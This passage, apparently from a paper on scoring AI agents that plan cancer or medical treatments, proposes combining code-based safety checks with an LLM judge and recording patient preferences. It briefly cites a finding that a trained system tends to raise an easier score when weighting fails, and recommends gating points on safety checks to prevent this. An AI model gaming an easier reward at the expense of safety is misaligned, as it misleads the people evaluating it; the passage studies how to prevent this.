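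Lists of accepted regimens go out of date, and a rigid list would again reject good plans. Code is therefore best used to rule out clearly unsafe plans, leaving the judge to compare the rest. Liu and colleagues found that giving an important score more weight often fails when another score is easier to raise. Counting the easier score only once the important one passed a threshold worked better in their study. Treatment planning could combine code and the judge in the same way, with points for reasoning and communication counting only if the plan passes every safety check.

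Neither code nor a judge can score a plan against a patient's preference if nobody recorded it. Chen and colleagues name patient preference among the reasons for choosing one treatment over another, but their structured record has no dedicated field for it. If the 66-year-old woman's record included that she plays the piano and dreads numb fingers, the agent could ask about this, and a rubric could reward a plan that takes it into account.
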